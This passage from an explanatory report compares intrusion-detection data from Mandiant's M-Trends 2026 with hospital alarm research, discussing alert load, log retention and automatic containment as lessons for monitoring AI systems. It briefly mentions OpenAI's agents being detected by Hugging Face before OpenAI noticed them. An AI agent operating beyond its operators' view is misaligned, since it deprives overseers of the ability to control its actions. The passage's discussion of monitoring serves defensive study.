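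Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that the security company investigated in 2025. The intruders stayed undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers.

| Who first reported the intrusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 43% | 52% |
| An outsider | 43% | 34% |
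| The attacker | 14% | 14% |

Attackers who announce themselves mostly do so to demand a ransom. Intrusions that organisations learned of from an outside report had lasted a median of 25 days, compared with nine days for those they found themselves.

These figures measure the detection delay, from onset to discovery, whereas the hospital studies mostly measure what happens after a warning sign appears. A 14-day delay in detecting an intruder could mean that the organisation ignored an alert for two weeks or that it never received one. Mandiant's data also include only cases serious enough for somebody to call in investigators.

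AI companies depend partly on outsiders for warnings. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and Anthropic learned of its stolen key from an outside tip. Hospitals have begun to rely on these warnings too, through the helplines for patients' families.

Old records are important when intrusions take a long time to detect. Mandiant found that intrusions using one stealthy program lasted 393 days on average, while a typical company keeps its logs for 90 days. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 90 days, it could not have found its January break-in in August.

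### Where security and hospitals agree

Findings from hospitals and AI monitoring are most similar on alarm load. In both fields, most alarms need no action, and people respond more slowly when there are more alarms.

In security, neither the account of Target nor Mandiant's figures show whether organisations respond sooner when one person is in charge of an incident. OpenAI's incident suggests that such ownership matters, but the analogy is supposed to explain that incident, so the incident can't also count as independent support.

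The greatest difference is in the authority to act. Hospitals have tried to let more people call for help, while security tools can act before anyone calls. Target's software could have deleted the malware automatically if staff had allowed it to. The case for such automatic action has grown stronger as attackers have become faster. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before that hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

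Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority. This conflicts with the evidence on alarm load if people have to check every alert themselves. They would soon be in the same position as the intensive care nurses who had 80 false or harmless alarms in two hours and typically took 16 minutes to respond. The advice makes more sense if software isolates the affected machine first and a person checks afterwards.
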